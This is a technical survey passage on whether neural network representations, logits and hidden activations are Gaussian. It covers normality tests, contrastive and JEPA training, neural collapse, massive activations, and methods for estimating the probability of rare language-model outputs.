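Betser and colleagues measured how much the lengths of representations vary and applied two normality tests to each coordinate. The Anderson–Darling test compares a sample's whole distribution with a normal one, giving extra weight to the tails, and a coordinate passes if the statistic is below 0.752. The D'Agostino–Pearson test combines skewness and kurtosis, and a coordinate passes if its p-value is above 0.05. An exactly normal coordinate would pass each test about 95 percent of the time.

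| Representation | Average Anderson–Darling value | Coordinates passing Anderson–Darling | Coordinates passing D'Agostino–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary data, linear encoder, before training | 1.64 | 30% | 15% |
| The same, after 100 epochs of InfoNCE | 0.42 | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, supervised | 3.3 | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, InfoNCE | 0.43 | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| MS-COCO, ResNet-34, supervised | 10.01 | 0% | 0% |
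| MS-COCO, DenseNet, supervised | 2.98 | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| MS-COCO, DINO | 0.44 | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| MS-COCO, CLIP images | 0.47 | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| MS-COCO, CLIP captions | 0.53 | 94.0% | 99.4% |

They also trained linear encoders on 1,024 independent coordinates from a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and on a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters. In both cases every output coordinate passed both tests. The Laplace result is weak evidence that the loss had an effect, because a linear encoder that spreads its weights over 1,024 independent inputs has nearly normal outputs even without training, by the central limit theorem. The sparse binary data are better evidence, because the same encoder's outputs were far from normal until it was trained. Betser and colleagues point out that the encoder cannot have recovered a hidden Gaussian variable from those data, which are discrete.

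The representations of a two-layer ReLU network also became steadily more Gaussian during InfoNCE training on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 comparison is the most informative because its two networks had the same architecture and initial weights and differed only in their loss. The standard deviation of the representation's length was 50 percent of its mean after supervised training and 9 percent after contrastive training.

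The pretrained models differ in architecture as well as training objective, so architecture may explain part of the gap. The last features of a ResNet are normally averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, while CLIP and DINO are transformers, whose features can be negative. Neither CLIP nor DINO fits the theorem exactly, because CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINO learned without labels and without pushing different items apart. Passing the D'Agostino–Pearson test is still meaningful, because with the 5,000 MS-COCO images, a skewness of 0.1 would usually be enough to fail.

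### Separate classes in a nearly Gaussian distribution

The coordinates of a representation can be nearly normal even when the network keeps its classes separate. Suppose there are ten equally common classes in 512 dimensions, and each coordinate has variance 1. Randomly drawn class centres account for a tenth of that variance, and Gaussian noise accounts for the rest. In one coordinate, two class centres typically differ by about 0.45, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.95, so the histogram looks like a single bell curve.

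Over 512 coordinates these small differences add up to a distance of about 10 between any two centres. Along the line that joins them, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.95, so the midpoint is more than five standard deviations from both, and a linear classifier would almost never confuse the two classes. The histogram of all items projected onto that line has three peaks, one for each of the two classes and a larger one in between for the other eight.

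The whole vector in this example is not an isotropic Gaussian. Its variance is about 6.6 in the nine dimensions that the centres span and 0.9 in all the others. Tests of single coordinates do not detect this difference. An exact standard Gaussian leaves less room between classes, because by the isoperimetric inequality no wide gap can separate its two halves.

### Neural collapse

Supervised training can instead make representations far from Gaussian. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. The representations of each class converged towards a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common average, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles between every pair. With C classes, the cosine of that angle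 approached −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes. The weight vectors of the last layer lined up with the class means.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes this arrangement, a regular simplex, as provably optimal for the standard supervised losses. The arrangement requires conditions that many networks do not meet. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), these include continuing to train after the error reaches zero and having at most d + 1 classes, where d is the dimension of the representation.

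After full collapse with ten balanced classes, each class score takes one value on a tenth of the training inputs and another value on the rest. The score's distribution has a skewness of 2.7 and a Kolmogorov distance of 0.53 from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. But with 1,000 classes, the class means form the high-dimensional simplex described earlier, so most of their projections would look like bell curves even though the representations occupy only 1,000 points.

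### Imposing the shape

Some methods try to make representations Gaussian during training. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, change the normalisation layers inside a network. An ordinary normalisation layer rescales each unit's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1. Their layer then applies an increasing function with one adjustable parameter, chosen to make the values as close to normal as that family of functions allows, and adds Gaussian noise during training. They aim for a normal distribution because, among all distributions with a given variance, it has the highest entropy and retains the most information when Gaussian noise is added.

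In a vision transformer, the new layer raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.5 to 75.3 percent and on CIFAR-100 from 66.4 to 70.1 percent. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 88.9 to 90.4 percent. These comparisons change the shape of the distribution and the noise together, so they do not show how much each contributed. The transformation can remove skewness but not every departure from normality. For example, if a unit's values have two symmetric peaks, the best parameter makes the transformation the identity, so the peaks remain. Even if each unit is normally distributed, the layer may not be jointly normal.

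*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses a penalty that pushes the whole representation toward a standard Gaussian. It trains an encoder so that the representations of several views of an image agree, and the penalty replaces InfoNCE's comparison between different images. Without some such penalty, the encoder could map every image to the same point.

Their case for this target assumes that nobody yet knows what the representation will be used for. If someone later fits a linear predictor by least squares, the total variance of its coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/λ_k, where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance matrix. Two eigenvalues of 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5, so equal eigenvalues are best for a fixed total variance. This supports identity covariance but not a Gaussian shape. The argument for a Gaussian shape uses predictors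 that average the labels of nearby points. Such an average is biased wherever the density slopes, because more neighbours come from the denser side. The bias grows with the mean squared slope of the log density, which a Gaussian minimises for a given total variance. In one dimension with variance 1, this mean squared slope is 1 for the normal distribution and 2 for the Laplace distribution.

LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution, because a vector is jointly normal exactly when all its projections are normal. LeJEPA reached 79 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on its representations, and it worked with about 50 architectures on a ten-class subset.

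### Do LeJEPA's representations become Gaussian?

Random projections are a weak check for Gaussianity, because most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 representations to a random 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test rejected none of these batches as non-Gaussian, and only 10 percent of those confined to 32 dimensions.

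Using more directions did not help. For Gaussian data with rank 48, the variance along a random direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.10, while sampling error alone gives the measured variance a standard deviation of 0.09 in a batch of 256. A batch of 1,024 was large enough to reveal the missing dimensions. Inner products between pairs of representations reveal them in smaller batches, because directions in a smaller space overlap more. For rank 48, the average squared inner product in a batch of 256 is at least 0.0170, about 11 standard deviations above the 0.0156 expected for a full-rank Gaussian.

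The same weakness showed up in training. Das and Chaudhari measured how many dimensions the variance was effectively spread over in a LeJEPA encoder's 64-dimensional representations. The number was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200, while an isotropic distribution would give 64.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that a standard Gaussian is the wrong target. The alignment part of the loss is lower if images whose views disagree have shorter representations, so length comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in a standard Gaussian vector. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length and direction. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 78.9 percent with SIGReg, 81.0 percent with the new penalties, and 80.0 percent when a third penalty enforced independence between length and direction. Length then helped indicate which images the model would classify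 correctly. In an encoder trained with a refined version of the method, the tenth of ImageNet validation images with the longest representations had an accuracy of 91.8 percent, compared with 76.7 percent overall.

### Is a Gaussian shape a good target?

Balestriero and LeCun's argument concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, but real tasks are not chosen to be the worst case. Several groups have proposed other target distributions. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) uses the uniform distribution on a sphere, which is nearly the same as a Gaussian in high dimensions. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses a distribution whose samples contain many exact zeros, to make representations sparse. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) argues that treating all directions alike can misrepresent data with a known structure, such as sequences and graphs.

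*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal versions of LeJEPA and InfoNCE have the same optimum once representations are scaled to length 1. It also shows that matching only the mean and covariance is not enough. Away from the optimum, the two losses can favour different encoders. In controlled experiments, LeJEPA kept details specific to one view, which training should discard, unless the alignment term had enough weight.

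*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) shows that the shape of a representation's distribution determines little else about the representation. If representations are Gaussian, InfoNCE reduces to a loss that depends only on alignment and the covariance matrix, and training with that simpler loss gave almost identical results. For some simple image alterations, one exact optimum of the simpler loss measures the image's power at any chosen set of spatial frequencies below a cutoff and rescales each one. For large images the underlying frequency coefficients are nearly Gaussian, so each power roughly follows an exponential distribution, which has skewness 2. Randomly rotating this representation leaves the loss unchanged but makes the coordinates nearly normal if there are many frequencies. Since any set of frequencies below the cutoff is optimal, there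 is no reason to expect the features to be useful for recognition. Useful features emerged only with harder alterations and the constraints of a particular architecture.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) makes a related point about predicting missing text from its context. SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of the representations, whose variation is the sum of a part that the context explains and a part that it does not. The overall distribution can be exactly isotropic even as the part explained by the context shrinks to zero.

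## How close to normal are the outputs of trained networks?

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and a language model computes one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Like other last-layer outputs, logits are projections of the network's last hidden vector.

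The theorems about wide random networks don't cover trained weights, so how close a trained network's outputs are to normal has to be measured. The answer depends on whether one varies the input, the weights, the token whose logit one looks at, or the coordinate of a single hidden vector.

### How to check for a normal shape

A histogram shows the centre of a distribution well, but events rarer than about one in a thousand are too small to see on it. A quantile plot shows these more clearly. It plots the sorted values against those that a normal sample of the same size would typically contain. For the outputs f(x) of a network, the plot estimates the increasing map T that turns a normal variable into f(x). A straight line means the distribution is normal. If the plot bends above the line at the right end and below it at the left, the tails are heavier than normal.

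Formal tests reduce the comparison to one number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the Kolmogorov distance between the data and a normal distribution. The Shapiro–Wilk test uses a statistic W, roughly the squared correlation between the two sets of quantiles in the quantile plot. 1 − W is about the share of the variance from the nonlinear terms in the Hermite expansion of T. W is close to 1 for a normal distribution and about 0.955 for a uniform distribution.

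The result of a normality test depends heavily on the sample size. When the mean and standard deviation are estimated from the same n values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects normality at the 5 percent level if the distance exceeds about 0.89/√n. The earlier mixture of two normal distributions with variances 1/2 and 3/2 is about 0.02 from normal. With 500 values the threshold is 0.04, so the mixture usually passes, despite its heavy tails. With 100,000 values the threshold is 0.003, and the mixture fails almost every time.

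A normality test with a large enough sample will reject almost any real network, because outputs are rarely exactly normal. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, derive the exact output distribution of a trained ReLU network whose inputs follow a Gaussian mixture. The network is linear plus a constant on each region of input space where the same units are active, so its output is a mixture of Gaussians truncated at the regions' edges. For example, the absolute value |x₁| has two regions, each of which contributes a half-normal distribution. In a large network the pieces may add up to a nearly normal distribution, but they add up to an exactly normal one only in special cases.

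*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests whether the outputs of single neurons in language models are normally distributed over texts about one concept. Almost all of the neurons pass, but the test allows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of up to 0.1 from normal, and a uniform distribution, at 0.057, would also pass. The kurtosis is better evidence. It averaged close to 3, the value for a normal distribution, while a uniform distribution has 1.8. However, the average could be close to 3 even if individual neurons deviate in opposite directions. Even if every neuron is normal within each concept, its distribution over all texts is a mixture, which can have several peaks.

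### Logits when the weights or the tokens vary

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested whether logits are normally distributed when the weights are random. They used a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The network was a small classifier of MNIST digits, and after training each weight was an independent normal variable with its own mean and variance. For each image, they drew 500 sets of weights and recorded the logit of the correct digit. These logits passed a normality test for only 2 of 1,000 images. With 3,000 draws per image, the ten logits together failed a test of joint normality for every image. But the distribution of each logit on its own was consistent with a single peak, so the failures do not come from separate clusters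 in any one logit.

They also pooled the logits for each digit over many images and weight draws and tested 5,000 values. W ranged from 0.983 for the digit 6 to 0.9984 for the digit 0, and the test rejected normality for all ten digits. With 5,000 values, it rejects whenever W is below about 0.9993. For the digit 0, the nonlinear terms of T account for 0.16 percent of the variance, so the logit is within 0.04 standard deviations of a normal variable in root mean square, compared with 0.13 for the digit 6. Rejection for a single image requires a larger departure from normality, because with 500 values the test rejects only when W is below about 0.994.

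For language models, one can also fix the input and look at how the logits vary across tokens. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For one random prompt, a quantile plot showed that the logits departed from a normal distribution in the tails, while a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom fitted closely. The paper's own theory had modelled the logits as jointly normal.

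The two distributions are similar in the centre. Scaled to the same variance, they are about 0.04 apart in Kolmogorov distance. But under this t distribution, about 33 tokens would be expected to have logits more than five standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.01 under the normal distribution. The difference matters because softmax gives most of the probability to the few tokens with the largest logits. Timor and colleagues found that the probabilities have even heavier upper tails, which neither distribution fitted.

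This measurement projects the tokens' weight vectors onto the direction of one hidden vector, so it doesn't show how one token's logit varies over inputs. Most directions would probably give a bell curve, but training has shaped this one to separate likely tokens from unlikely ones.

### Hidden activations

*Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden states entering the fully connected part of a transformer block as single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work that found sharper, Laplace-like distributions inside the blocks. *RDQ* (2026), by contrast, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA-3-8B fail a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and concludes that a Gaussian assumption is invalid for most of the model.

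These reports can both be right, because a p-value does not measure how far a distribution is from normal. One of the failing layers had a p-value of 0.003. With 1,000 values, that corresponds to a distance of about 0.057, which is as far from normal as a uniform distribution. With a million values, it corresponds to a distance of only 0.002. This layer's histogram had two peaks, which is a clearer sign of a real departure from normality than the p-value.

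In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) studied how the coordinates of a single vector vary for a fixed text and position. They trained a model the size of GPT-2, with 768 coordinates in the residual stream and 3,072 hidden units in the fully connected part of each block. Before training, the inputs to the hidden units had an excess kurtosis near 0. After 4,500 training steps, their excess kurtosis in the first block was between 29 and 79 for all sixteen vectors measured. The residual stream just after this block had a median excess kurtosis of −0.12. The median for the hidden units over all twelve blocks was 0.5, so the first block was an extreme case.

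The residual stream can be nearly normal even when the hidden units are this uneven, because each of its coordinates is a weighted sum over all of them. Before training, the weights of that sum are Gaussian, so the coordinates are exactly normal for any hidden values. Zhou and Bordelon argue that in large networks the coordinates stay normal during training with some optimizers, including Muon, which they used here, because Muon's updates do not favour any particular set of axes in the residual stream. Adam, the more common optimizer, adjusts every weight separately and does not in general preserve the normal shape.

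Many language models have a few coordinates with extreme values. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in a layer. If one of 1,000 coordinates equals 1,000 and the rest are standard normal, that coordinate accounts for 99.9 percent of the squared length, and the kurtosis across coordinates is close to 1,000. These extreme values often stay nearly constant from input to input and act like a bias term, so a value that is extreme compared with other coordinates need not be extreme compared with the same coordinate's values on other inputs. This may be why *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's largest activation hardly changed when measured on 1,000 or 2,000 texts instead of 5,000.

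The size of the largest activations varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in LLaMA-3-8B. In models with very large activations, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers, while in other models it takes hundreds. Training choices matter too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that one group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by replacing Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring particular axes.

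### Estimating rare outputs

Some applications depend entirely on the tails. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. A harmful output that never occurs in testing can still occur once a model handles many more inputs, or when someone looks for inputs that cause it.

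They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of input text, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish words. The tokens in each input were independent. The rare event was that a chosen target token had the largest logit. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model, so simple sampling would usually return zero.

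The simplest method assumes a normal distribution. For each input, let Δ be the target's logit minus the largest logit. Δ is 0 if the target wins and negative otherwise. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of Δ over the sampled inputs, a normal fit puts the probability that Δ reaches 0 at Φ(μ/σ). For the targets in this experiment, a correct fit would have 0 between 4.3 and 6 standard deviations above the mean. Wu and Hilton used a more flexible version,

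exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and chose a, b, c and ε to match the known true probabilities as well as possible. They recalibrated the other methods in a similar way, and scored each target with parameters fitted to the others.

The score for an estimate q of a true probability p was the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions.

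| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to Δ | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same probability, and in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution it was worse. Even with the recalibration, its typical error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of 11 to 12. If Δ had the same shape for every token, normal or not, μ/σ would determine the probability, and the recalibration could correct much of the error. The small gain suggests that the tails differ from token to token.

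Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the model output the target token more often, and weights each input to correct for the change. It doesn't assume a shape for the output distribution. One version raises the probability of individual input tokens that push the target's logit up. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that work together. It did best on the largest model. Both versions must find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton note that this can be impossible, for example if a model computes a cryptographic hash, even when the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

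*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that quadratic logit decomposition replaced an earlier attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, because the centre of the distribution was a poor guide to its tails. The method splits the last hidden vector into a component along one important direction and a remainder, using a linear change of coordinates to make the two uncorrelated. It then pairs every component with every remainder, so 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This is correct if the two parts are independent, which they would be if the vector were Gaussian. With many more samples, the method stopped improving while it was still worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption fails.

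Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs. They object to the recalibration because it requires the probabilities one wants to estimate. Without it, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. If half of the samples pass each stage, for example, 30 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. The method has to assume a distribution for the hidden vectors. In matched settings, assuming a Gaussian gave a median loss 5.12 times as high as assuming a Student t distribution. Even with the t distribution, the method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs, and they traced these errors to a mismatch in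 the tails. Under a loss that treats errors in both directions about equally, the method beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The decomposition did better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that statistics of whole texts generated at random from a prompt have strongly non-Gaussian distributions. It attributes this to correlations between tokens, since each token depends on those before it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples more heavily from partly written texts that seem to be heading towards the rare event, so it doesn't need to assume a shape for the distribution. Wu and colleagues suggest extending their cumulant method to partly trained networks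 by treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part.

### How a good fit can have the wrong tail

Suppose a network's output is standard normal for 99 percent of inputs, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for the other 1 percent, perhaps texts in an unusual format. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 1.04. A normal distribution fitted to this mean and standard deviation gives the following probabilities.

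| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | Normal fit | True divided by fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 15.9% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.24% | 0.13% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.085% | 0.0032% | 27 |
| 5 | 0.042% | 0.000029% | about 1,450 |

The Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions is only 0.007, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 5,000 values, which has a threshold of 0.0125, would usually miss the difference. The excess kurtosis of 1.6 would reveal it. Direct sampling would too, because an output five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 2,400 inputs.

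If the unusual inputs are one in a million, a sample of 65,536 inputs has a 94 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case no test on that sample can detect them. But outputs more than six standard deviations above the mean are 24 times as likely as the fit predicts.

The isoperimetric tail bound never underestimates a tail if the inputs are standard Gaussian and L is correct, but it can be far too high because L must be at least the function's steepest slope. In the example with 1 percent of unusual inputs, the increasing map T has a slope of up to 5.2, so L is at least 5.2. With L = 5.2, the bound on the probability of an output five standard deviations above the median is 16 percent. The true value is 0.042 percent, so the bound is about 380 times too high, while the normal fit is 1,450 times too low.

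For a real network the bound is usually much looser, because L can be far larger than the standard deviation of the outputs. If L is 100 times the standard deviation, the bound is 48 percent at five standard deviations and falls to one in a million only at 475. The bound doesn't apply to Wu and Hilton's experiments, because their inputs are strings of discrete tokens, not Gaussian vectors.
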